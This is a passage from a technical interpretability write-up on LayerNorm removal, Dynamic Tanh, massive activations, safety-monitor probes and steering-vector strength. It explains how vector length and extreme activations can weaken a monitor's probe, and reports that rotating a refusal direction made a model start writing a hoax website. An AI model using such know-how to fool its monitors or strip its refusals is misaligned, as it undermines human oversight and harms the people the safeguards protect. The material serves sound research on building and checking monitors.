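On OpenWebText, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.067 in the smallest model and by 0.014 to 0.025 in the others. An increase of 0.025 means about 2.5% higher perplexity. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit. On the filtered Pile, the loss was 0.025 to 0.096 higher than for the original models, which had no fine-tuning, but fine-tuning alone accounts for part of that increase.

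On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the whole difference in the averages, with losses of up to 5 million on single tokens. In each, the problem began just after a line break, at a tab, a page-break character or a second line break, and these combinations were missing from the fine-tuning data. Anyone using such a model should therefore check its worst-case losses as well as its average.

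### What became easier to interpret

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the true effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

The zero follows from the algebra, because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. The 49% is more informative, but it covers only attention heads in one small model and comes from single logits. A new divisor rescales all the logits together, and any shift they share leaves the probabilities unchanged. The error could therefore be quite different for the gap between two tokens' logits, and that gap matters more for what the model writes.

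Another method, attribution patching, didn't improve. It approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, inserts an activation from another, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient, which is much cheaper:

change ≈ gradient · (inserted activation − original activation)

Normalization looked like an obvious source of error in gradient-based estimates. Suppose the output is the first entry of a two-entry residual stream after RMSNorm. When the stream is (1, 0), the output's gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of replacing the stream with (0, 1) is zero. The output actually falls from 1.41 to 0.

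The researchers tested this with 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. Removing LayerNorm increased the error by an average of 0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Most of the error on this task must therefore come from other nonlinear steps, such as attention and GELU.

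Removing LayerNorm confirmed that confidence neurons work through it. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest neurons with their averages changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was weaker in the fine-tuned control than in the original model, so fine-tuning explains some of the decline.

The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. This limits its use as a stand-in for the original. Its attributions are exact, but they apply to a model that lacks one of the original's ways of controlling confidence.

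### Why the final normalization is different

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, offer an explanation for this overconfidence. With a final normalization, lengthening the last vector h doesn't change the logits, so training can't reduce the loss that way. Without one, the logits z grow in proportion to h. The slope of the loss as h gets longer is then proportional to

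p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … − z_correct

where the p's are the predicted probabilities. This is the average logit minus the correct token's logit, so it is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit. Training therefore keeps making h longer. For example, with logits of 2 for the correct token and 0 for the only alternative, the loss is 0.127. Doubling h reduces it to 0.018 without changing the prediction.

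They removed normalization gradually from all layers at once instead of layer by layer, and added a penalty that keeps the last vector's size near a fixed target. With no normalization left, their GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.53 when only the final normalization was kept and 2.47 for the control. So the failure that Baroni and colleagues saw isn't inevitable.

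Removing every normalization layer except the final one doesn't correct the error in direct logit attribution, because that method freezes only the final normalization's divisor. It does help with tracing how one layer's output affects a later layer.

There is little evidence on larger or newer models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models from scratch only up to 30 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function, which raised the loss by 0.009. But the baseline was the model before 5,000 further training steps, and that extra training probably offset some of the increase from removing the normalizations.

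### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced normalization from the start of training with a function that acts on each entry separately:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here α is a single learned number, and γ and β are a learned gain and bias. The formula uses tanh because plotting LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs often gives a similar S-shaped curve. Each token's plot is a straight line, which is flatter when the token's entries are more spread out. Together, the lines form an S that compresses extreme values.

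Dynamic Tanh has no shared divisor, so a component can affect an entry of the output only if it writes to the same entry of the stream. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study of small language models, used Dynamic Tanh because this separation makes it practical to compute how each input of an MLP block affects each output.

Attribution still isn't exact, because the components' separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. If α is 0.5 and two components each add 2 to an entry, each alone would give tanh(1) = 0.76, but together they give tanh(2) = 0.96. Dynamic Tanh also passes on the stream's length and mean, so the next layer can use signals that normalization would have hidden. Because it acts on each entry separately, it gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Single coordinates may therefore be more meaningful than in an RMSNorm model, though this is an untested inference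 from the architecture.

In Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, the loss with Dynamic Tanh was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm. Later tests have been less favourable:

- Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The loss was 2.97 with Dynamic Tanh and 2.94 with LayerNorm. Their own replacement, Derf, uses another S-shaped function, erf(αx + s), and matched LayerNorm.
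- Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The loss was 2.894 with Dynamic Tanh and 2.877 with RMSNorm.
- Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, tested GPT-2-style models with up to 3.78 billion parameters. With 118 million training tokens, Dynamic Tanh raised the loss by 10% to 28% at every size. These runs were far shorter than normal training, so they say more about early learning than about finished models.

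Verma also found that two of six small Llama-style runs with Dynamic Tanh failed to learn. In follow-up tests, all three runs with a GELU-based layer instead of SwiGLU succeeded, but some runs with changes to other parts of the architecture still failed. The failures likely happened because SwiGLU's multiplication produces large values, which push tanh into its flat range. SwiGLU is common, so this is an obstacle to adopting Dynamic Tanh.

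The function that Byun and colleagues propose did better than RMSNorm, with a loss of 2.802 at 1 billion parameters. But it computes γ ⊙ tanh(λx/(κs)), where λ and κ are constants and s is the size of the token's own vector, so the entries again share a divisor. With λ = 1 and κ = 10, one of the settings they discuss, the input to tanh is typically about 0.1, where the curve is almost straight. The function is then close to RMSNorm with a soft limit on extreme values, so it offers little help with attribution.

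### Raw or normalized input for a probe

A probe on the raw stream flags a token when w·x + b is above zero. After RMSNorm, a probe with the same w and b flags it when w·x + br is above zero, where r is the token's root mean square. If b is 0, the two probes flag the same tokens. Otherwise, normalization makes the threshold on w·x proportional to r.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words and found little difference between using the raw stream and the normalized one. At the best layer, the probes recovered 77.6% of links from the raw stream and 77.4% from the normalized one. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where the stream's vectors become much longer. A safety monitor with a fixed threshold may be more sensitive to vector length than these probes were.

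Normalizing first makes sense when vector length varies for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector reaches a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. A monitor that reports the highest score in a prompt could respond to that token every time. Normalizing also helps when one threshold has to work across several layers, or when the question is what the next layer can use. The probe should use the same type of normalization as the model, subtracting the mean only if the model does.

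The disadvantage is that unrelated content can lower a normalized score. Suppose a harmful request contributes 3 along the probe's direction. If the rest of the stream has length 4 at right angles to it, the total length is 5 and the normalized score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the rest has length 12, the normalized score falls to 0.24. The raw score is 3 in both cases. The next layer also receives the weaker signal, but a monitor may need to detect a harmful request whether or not the model is about to act on it.

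A builder who isn't sure can give the probe both kinds of information:

s = w·(x/r) + v log r + b

The weight v shows how much the probe relies on length. Fitting a second probe on log r alone is also worthwhile. If it does nearly as well as the full probe, the labels may correlate with something incidental, such as a token's position or unusual formatting. The builder should then balance the examples for length and refit the probe. If length still helps on new kinds of prompt, keeping it as a separate input is safer than leaving it mixed into the raw score.

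### When a frozen scale misleads

The error from freezing the divisor depends on how much of the stream's length comes from the component. If a component is at right angles to the rest and its length is a fraction f of the total, removing it multiplies the divisor by √(1 − f²). The remaining logits then grow by 0.5% for f = 0.1 and by 15% for f = 0.5.

A frozen scale is therefore reasonable for a small component, but risky for a very large one or for many components removed at once. It is also risky at the first token, where a few components can make up most of the activation's length, and for any question about confidence. A component's cosine with the output directions won't reveal its effect on confidence, because confidence neurons overlap very little with those directions.

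At the final normalization, the frozen calculation can be checked without rerunning the model. The check involves subtracting the component, recomputing the divisor, and comparing the new logits with those from the frozen calculation. This takes one more normalization and one more multiplication by the output matrix. If the two agree, the frozen version is more convenient because its shares add up to the logit. If they don't, the recomputed effect is the one to report, even though such effects generally don't add up to the total. In Gemma models, the component to subtract is the layer's output after its extra normalization.

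## Dealing with extreme activations

In most large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values at a few tokens that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These massive activations can dominate a monitor's averages and training, even though they contain almost no information about the behaviour it should detect.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition of a massive activation as one with an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. It adds that these thresholds miss the same pattern in small models, where the values are lower. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Other work finds massive activations in Llama-3-8B, so the low figure may depend on which tokens the study measured.

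Tokens with extreme activations are usually also attention sinks, which receive a large share of later tokens' attention regardless of the sinks' content. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* lists the first token, punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the" and "of" among the sinks.

### What one huge coordinate does to a reading

Suppose two tokens have opposite values in three coordinates. The table shows what changes when both also have a value of 400 in a fourth.

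| Quantity | Fourth coordinate 0 | Fourth coordinate 400 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, −2, 2, 0) | (1, −2, 2, 400) |
| Second token | (−1, 2, −2, 0) | (−1, 2, −2, 400) |
| Length of each | 3 | 400.01 |
| Cosine similarity | −1 | 0.9999 |
| First token after RMSNorm | (0.67, −1.33, 1.33, 0) | (0.005, −0.010, 0.010, 2.000) |

Extreme activations also distort averages. If one token in 100 has a value of 400 in the fourth coordinate and the others have 0, the average there is 4. Suppose a behaviour raises the first coordinate by 1, and the examples without the behaviour happen to contain two extreme tokens per hundred instead of one. The difference of averages is then (1, 0, 0, −4), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the true direction, (1, 0, 0, 0).

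When a probe is trained by gradient descent, each weight's update is proportional to its input value. A token with a value of 400 in the fourth coordinate therefore moves the fourth weight as far as 400 tokens with a value of 1 and the same error. Standardizing each coordinate creates a different problem, because it shrinks ordinary changes in a coordinate that has extreme values. If one token in a hundred has a value of 400, the standard deviation is about 40, so a change of 1 becomes 0.025.

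The damage also depends on the type of probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes a probe that scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the average positive example minus its cosine similarity to the average negative one. If the two tokens in the table are those averages, an activation identical to the positive average scores 2 without the extreme coordinate and 0.0001 with it. The paper's attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. A query weight of just 0.02 on the fourth coordinate would give the extreme token a logit of 8. If the other tokens in a 1,000-token sequence had logits of 0, the extreme token would get about 75% of the total weight.

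Massive activations also distort principal components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in models with large middle-layer activations, one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while other models need hundreds. Keeping only the top few components before fitting a probe could therefore discard nearly all the useful information.

### How an early layer produces the values

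*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers produces them, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

The explanation starts from an approximation. If SiLU(g) ≈ g at the affected tokens, a SwiGLU layer multiplies two linear maps of its normalized input n′. Coordinate k of its output is then

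m_k ≈ Σᵢ W_down[k,i] (w_gate,i · n′)(w_up,i · n′) = n′ᵀ S_k n′

where the sum runs over the neurons and S_k is a symmetric matrix built from their weights. For the few coordinates that become extreme, one eigenvalue λ_k of S_k is far larger than the others. With s for its unit eigenvector,

m_k ≈ λ_k (s · n′)²

RMSNorm gives n′ a length of √d, if the gain is folded into the weights. The projection s · n′ is therefore √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and n′, and squaring it gives

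m_k ≈ λ_k d cos²θ

The last line of the paper's derivation drops the square, giving √d cos θ instead of d cos²θ, which makes a large difference. In a stream of width 4,096, a random input has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so the output averages λ_k, while an input with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024λ_k.

The affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction s, so they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions. The first token reliably reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that more than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Delimiters such as full stops can produce them in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early attention heads.

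Middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates, so the extreme values persist until a late layer adds values that cancel them. Until then, normalization turns the affected tokens into nearly identical inputs, as it does to the two tokens in the table. Attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so attention heads can use these near-constant inputs as a default target.

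At these tokens, the raw stream may still contain ordinary information in its other coordinates, but the next layer receives very little of it. A probe could therefore detect information that the model can hardly use.

### Where the approximation fails

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption that SiLU(g) ≈ g in six models. They compared the gate values at the first token before and after SiLU. If the assumption held exactly, the two vectors' cosine similarity and length ratio would both be 1. They judged that it held approximately only in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity was 0.97 and the length ratio was 0.81. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.16.

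The squared growth still occurs with SiLU, which leaves large positive gates almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. If one input coordinate x grows while the rest stay fixed, the gates that open and their up-projections both grow in proportion to x, so the output grows as x². Suppressing the negative gates also makes the response one-sided, whereas the cos²θ formula gives the same output for s and −s.

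In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues traced the trigger to input coordinate 894, which averages about 8.8 at the first token. One of the layer's 8,192 neurons produces nearly all of the layer's response to a large value in that coordinate. When they fed the layer random vectors, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not if they moved it into either of two other coordinates.

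On real text, other coordinates must also help sustain the attention sink. Setting this coordinate to zero at the first token of each of ten sentences left that token's share of attention in the next layer near 89%. The share fell to about 46% only when the coordinate was set to −7.5 or below.

### Separating massive activations from attention sinks

Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style 7-billion-parameter models, most of them on 100 billion tokens, to test whether the two phenomena depend on each other. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one token receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

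| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with attention's input normalization moved to queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Ungated GELU MLP | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Attention gates that depend on the current activation, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
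| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalization and Dynamic Tanh shrink massive activations by a factor of 7 to 40 without worsening perplexity, but they leave attention sinks in place. Input-dependent gates nearly remove both, also without worsening perplexity. Massive activations don't require SwiGLU, since the GELU model's are almost as large. They even reached 637 in a model with only attention layers, where they built up gradually.

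The model in the last row had a lower sink ratio and much larger activations, but this may not be a real case of the reverse separation. The researchers measured the sink ratio over 64 tokens, and this model was not trained on predictions that early in a text, so it may still have had sinks at later positions.

### Whether large values regulate gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that massive activations grow because they keep gradients under control in training. When later tokens attend to a sink, their gradients flow back to it. For the value vector v_s, which holds what attention copies from token s,

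gradient at v_s = Σ_t a_ts g_t

where a_ts is the attention that token t gives to s, and g_t is the gradient at t's attention output. If 1,000 tokens each give the sink half their attention and their gradients share a component of 0.01, that component adds up to 5.

The gradient then passes back through RMSNorm, which limits it:

‖gradient at x‖ ≤ max|α| × ‖gradient at RMSNorm(x)‖ / r

Here α is the gain and r is the root mean square of x. Doubling r halves the limit, so a very large activation limits how much of the accumulated gradient reaches earlier layers. In the models Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

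To test whether gradients help cause massive activations, researchers multiplied each value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), where C is learned. This mainly shrinks short value vectors, which attention sinks tend to have, and weakens the gradients that flow back through them. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Massive activations shrank substantially, but the sinks remained. Altering only the gradients, and not the forward pass, had a similar effect. These results are good evidence that gradients help cause massive activations, at least in small models.

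McClendon and colleagues found that the reduction in gradient depends on the size of the whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate in their 51-million-parameter model changed the root mean square by only about 5%, and the gradient changed correspondingly. They also found that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, limits the peak activation. The peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve it. Similarly, the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' model was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it.

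*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that the model needs these extreme values. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch vector and a protected vector that alone determines the output, and the outlier appeared in both. But the protected vector receives its content from the scratch vector through a map initialized as the identity, so it may have inherited the outlier. In the same study, normalizing queries and keys cut the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one from 28.3 to 6.8 at a similar loss, which suggests that the model doesn't need most of the outlier's magnitude.

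The two accounts are partly compatible, because one describes how a trained layer produces the values and the other why training enlarges them. They disagree about whether the values grow mainly to give attention a constant input or mainly to reduce gradients. Two experiments could help to decide:

- **Supply the constant input directly.** A researcher could replace the first token's normalized attention input with a learned constant, while passing gradients back as if nothing had changed. If massive activations still grew, the gradient account would gain support. If they disappeared, their use by attention would be the better explanation.
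- **Measure gradients in the long-context model.** The model with activations of 38,470 should have strong gradients at its first token if the gradient account is right. Weak gradients there would be difficult for that account to explain.

### Activation functions that limit the growth

The caps in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 limit how large a gated neuron's output can get. Two other proposals change the shape of the gate instead.

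Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, keep SiLU for negative gates and replace it for positive ones with

f(g) = g^(m/(√g + 1)) σ(g), with m = 3

The neuron's output is f(g) × u, where g is the gate and u is the up-projection. If both are 10, SwiGLU gives 100 and PowLU about 53. If both are 100, SwiGLU gives 10,000 and PowLU about 351.

PowLU scored higher than SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks in a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens, and on 12 of 17 in one with 124 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, often by small margins. It also narrowed the range of the experts' hidden activations. In an 8-bit training run, PowLU avoided the sudden jumps in loss that occurred with SwiGLU and with a clamped SwiGLU, although SwiGLU was also stable at 16 bits.

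Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, go further with MemGLU, whose gate returns to zero for large inputs of either sign:

f(g) = c₀ tanh(g) sech(g)

Its positive peak is at g ≈ 0.88. Its loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's in models with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher in models with 30 million. The unoptimized code was about 10% slower at the larger size and used 19% more memory.

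Switching a SwiGLU model to a bounded gate after training increases its loss. When Ge and colleagues capped the positive gate outputs of trained models, the loss rose by 0.03 at 9 million parameters and by 0.12 at 30 million. Removing large positive outputs altogether raised it by 0.40 and 0.96, respectively.

Both papers tested stability or quality, but not monitoring. Judging from the formulas, shrinking the outputs could make the gate harder to read from them. PowLU's gate factor peaks at about 5.3 near g = 13 and falls to 3.5 at g = 100. MemGLU gives the same output for gates of 0.5 and about 1.41, and almost zero for a gate of 10. A monitor on either design should therefore read the gate before the activation function. Neither paper measured massive activations in the residual stream, so it is unclear how much either function would shrink them.

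### Checking a probe for extreme activations

1. Run the model on varied text in the format the monitor will receive. At every layer and token, record the largest absolute value, its coordinate and its ratio to the median. Mao and colleagues flagged an MLP whose largest output at the first token was above 100 and more than ten times the median. In a small model, use the ratio alone. High attention from later tokens is a useful second sign.
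2. Repeat the search for every model, and don't assume that the first token is the affected one. McClendon and colleagues found that the position can vary between training runs. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had none of their top three coordinates in common. Within one model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, so a modest sample of text should be enough to find the coordinates.
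3. Check any single token that the monitor reads, such as a line break at the end of the chat template. If it has massive activations, try a neighbouring token.
4. Exclude the affected tokens from averages, probe training and scoring. If one has to stay, replace its extreme coordinates with their averages over ordinary tokens. Dividing the vector by its length isn't enough, because that also shrinks the useful coordinates.
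5. Make these changes only in the monitor's copy of the activations. As described earlier, deleting a large coordinate inside a model can ruin its predictions.
6. Recompute any means and standard deviations from the cleaned data, then retrain the probe from scratch.
7. Compare the old and new probes on the same held-out examples, at the same false-alarm rate. Also fit a probe to the extreme coordinates alone. If it does well, check the labels for incidental correlations, as with vector length. If the old probe still does better on new kinds of prompt, the affected tokens may contain real evidence, and a separate probe for them is worth trying.
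8. For a steering vector, calculate how much of its squared length lies in the extreme coordinates. In the earlier example, (1, 0, 0, −4), the share is 94%. A vector like that needs recomputing from cleaned activations before anyone chooses its strength.

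## Setting the strength of a steering vector

The strength of a steering vector v is the factor α in x + αv. The same α can do almost nothing at one layer and ruin the output at another, because each later layer normalizes the residual stream and then applies nonlinear activation functions to it. Normalization limits the effect an added vector can have on the model, while gated neurons can amplify or reverse that effect.

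### An added vector as a rotation

Normalization removes the stream's length, so the next layer receives an added vector mainly as a rotation. If v has length 1 and is at right angles to a stream of length r, adding αv turns the stream by

θ = arctan(α/r)

A steering vector of length 10 turns a residual stream of length 50 by 11.3 degrees, but one of length 200 by only 2.9 degrees. Both lengths can occur in one model because the stream tends to grow from layer to layer.

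The angle also grows more slowly as α rises. With a stream of length 50, raising α from 0 to 10 turns the stream by 11.3 degrees, but raising it from 100 to 110 adds only 2.1 degrees. The total can't exceed 90 degrees, where the stream would point along v and the normalized input would contain nothing else.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, as α grows, the logits of a pre-norm model approach those it would compute from the normalized steering vector alone. This happens because every later sublayer receives a normalized input, so its output stays bounded while αv keeps growing. At very large α, the logits barely depend on the prompt, and increasing α further has almost no effect.

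### Relative strength

A simple remedy for varying lengths is to make the added vector a fixed fraction κ of the stream's own length:

x′ = x + κ‖x‖v

With κ = 0.2, steering turns a stream perpendicular to v by 11.3 degrees, whatever the stream's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength in proportion to the stream's length at each token.

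Raw α values transfer poorly between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from sycophancy, the best coefficient for a Gemma model was 2,000, while a Qwen model needed about 200 and began to degrade in some conditions at 500. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier methods at raw strengths of 3 to 4 on Mistral-7B and 13 to 16 on Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's own method moves activations along a sphere, and its best settings on a truthfulness test were much closer together, at 0.7 for Mistral, 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 for Qwen. Scaling by length therefore narrows the search for a good strength, but each model still needs its own sweep.

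The safer default is to leave the first token unsteered. Its massive activations make its vector very long, so a fixed α barely changes the vector's direction, while a strength scaled to the vector's length turns it as far as any other token's.

### Rotating instead of adding

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, set the angle directly. They choose a plane that contains the behaviour's direction and a second axis, then turn the part of the activation that lies in this plane:

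h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Here h_P is the activation's projection onto the plane, b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane, and θ is the target angle. The activation's component outside the plane and its total length stay the same. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation to the normalized input of every attention and MLP sublayer, rather than to the residual stream itself.

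In one experiment, researchers computed a refusal direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to create a hoax website that would cause panic. At a steering angle of 20 degrees, the model refused. At 100 degrees it described a fictional example but declined to build a real site, and at 200 degrees it began writing the site. At 300 degrees it called the request unethical and suggested a responsible alternative. The model complied most fully at 200 degrees, so a larger angle doesn't always produce more of the behaviour.

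When the activation's length is fixed, two older methods, vector addition and ablation, are special cases of rotation. Adding a vector rotates the activation by less than 180 degrees, and ablation, which removes the component along a direction, always leaves the activation at 90 degrees to that direction. Vu and Nguyen also offer an adaptive version that rotates only activations already aligned with the target feature.

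A rotation within a fixed plane changes only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. If this part has a tenth of the activation's length, no rotation can raise the activation's cosine with the behaviour's direction above 0.1. This may be one reason Angular Steering had little effect when Xenos and colleagues tried it on emotions. They took each method's best score among settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85%. Across three models, Angular Steering scored 18 to 27 out of 100, compared with 17 to 23 for the unsteered models and 59 to 79 for plain addition.

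Spherical steering avoids this limit by rotating the whole activation towards v. *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes one version, SphericalSteer, which first compares the activation with v and −v, then rotates it only if it points far enough towards −v. The rotation keeps the activation's original length.

Keeping the length of the activations fixed doesn't by itself protect a model's other abilities. Dalili and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness by moving its activations along a sphere, which raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 43.0% to 67.6%. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.7% to 0.6%. When they weakened or skipped steering on prompts unlike the training examples, GSM8K accuracy was 49.5% and the share of true and informative answers was still 63.6%.

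### How much the norms vary

Plain addition with one α turns every token's activation by a similar angle only if the activations have similar lengths. Dalili and colleagues measured the spread of these lengths, as the standard deviation divided by the mean, at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the layers in each group, for six of their eight models.

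| Model | First three layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2–13.4% | 1.7–8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4–12.3% | 3.5–8.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 10.8–16.5% | 2.1–8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1–4.3% | 1.8–3.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.8–11.5% | 5.4–12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6–2.9% | 2.2–14.6% |

These figures support the idea that activations at each layer lie near a sphere. With a spread of 8%, a strength that turns an average token by 11.3 degrees turns most others by between 10.5 and 12.3 degrees.

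The pattern is weaker for other tokens and models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured the spread in seven models, three quarters of the way through their layers. In the Llama and Qwen models, it was 6% to 9% at the last prompt token but 126% to 479% over all prompt tokens, mostly because of the first few tokens. Over generated tokens, it was 11% to 21% in the instruction-tuned models and 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

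Gemma-2-9B had a spread of 53% even at the last prompt token, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to Gemma's extra normalization. The normalization can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B has the same design and its spread was below 13% in Dalili and colleagues' data. Differences in model size, prompt format or the tokens measured may also matter.

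A wide spread in activation length across tokens is a problem for plain addition with a fixed α. It matters less for spherical steering, which keeps each token's activation at its original length.

### Separating the angle from the norm

Adding a vector changes the stream's direction and its length together. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects by writing each activation as

x = r(cv + √(1 − c²) q)

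where r is its length, v is the unit steering vector, c is the cosine between x and v, and q is the unit direction of everything else in x. They call c the concept score and use γ for the score a method aims for. Their six methods differ in whether they keep r and whether every token ends up with the same score.

| Method | Paper's label | Result | Keeps the length | Same score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
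| Plain addition | CAA | x + αv, with one α | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | CAA-r | The same, scaled back to length r | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | CAA-m | x + αv, with α set for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | S | r(γv + √(1 − γ²) q) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | AS | x turned towards v by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical steering | SN | β times the spherical result | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

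Matched addition finds each token's α from

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For a target score of 0.3 and a token at right angles to v, α is 15.7 if the token's length is 50 and 62.9 if it is 200. If the shorter token already has a score of 0.1, α is only 10.6.

The researchers first checked whether an activation's length carries information about concepts by training linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (on two datasets) in all seven models. Scaling the activations to length 1 never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and probes that used only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction. This held even in Gemma, where lengths vary a lot.

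They then steered every token at one layer, using the same vector for all methods. For methods with one global setting, they chose the setting that gave the desired average score. They measured success on the target task, accuracy on MMLU, and perplexity on Wikipedia text compared with the unsteered model.

Matched addition and spherical steering give each token the same direction, so they differ only in the length they give it. At low scores they performed similarly. At high scores, matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy, with similar average success on the target task. To study length alone, the researchers kept the spherical direction and varied the factor β. The table shows averages over the models and datasets. The second column assumes a token that starts at right angles to v.

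| Target score γ | Turn | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

At a score of 0.7, making the vector 20% longer nearly halved perplexity and lowered it in every run, but perplexity was still 84 times its normal level, which makes the model unusable. At 0.3, where the task gain was already close to its peak, length made almost no difference. Raising the score from 0.3 to 0.5 added about a point of task success but multiplied perplexity by four or five, which is a more useful result for choosing a strength.

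A longer vector probably helps because later layers produce poor outputs from a heavily steered input, and these outputs count for less when added to a longer stream. Matched addition is consistent with this explanation. For a token at right angles to v, it equals spherical steering with β = 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.4 at a score of 0.7. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer vector leaves more room for other information, but the next layer receives the same normalized input whatever β is.

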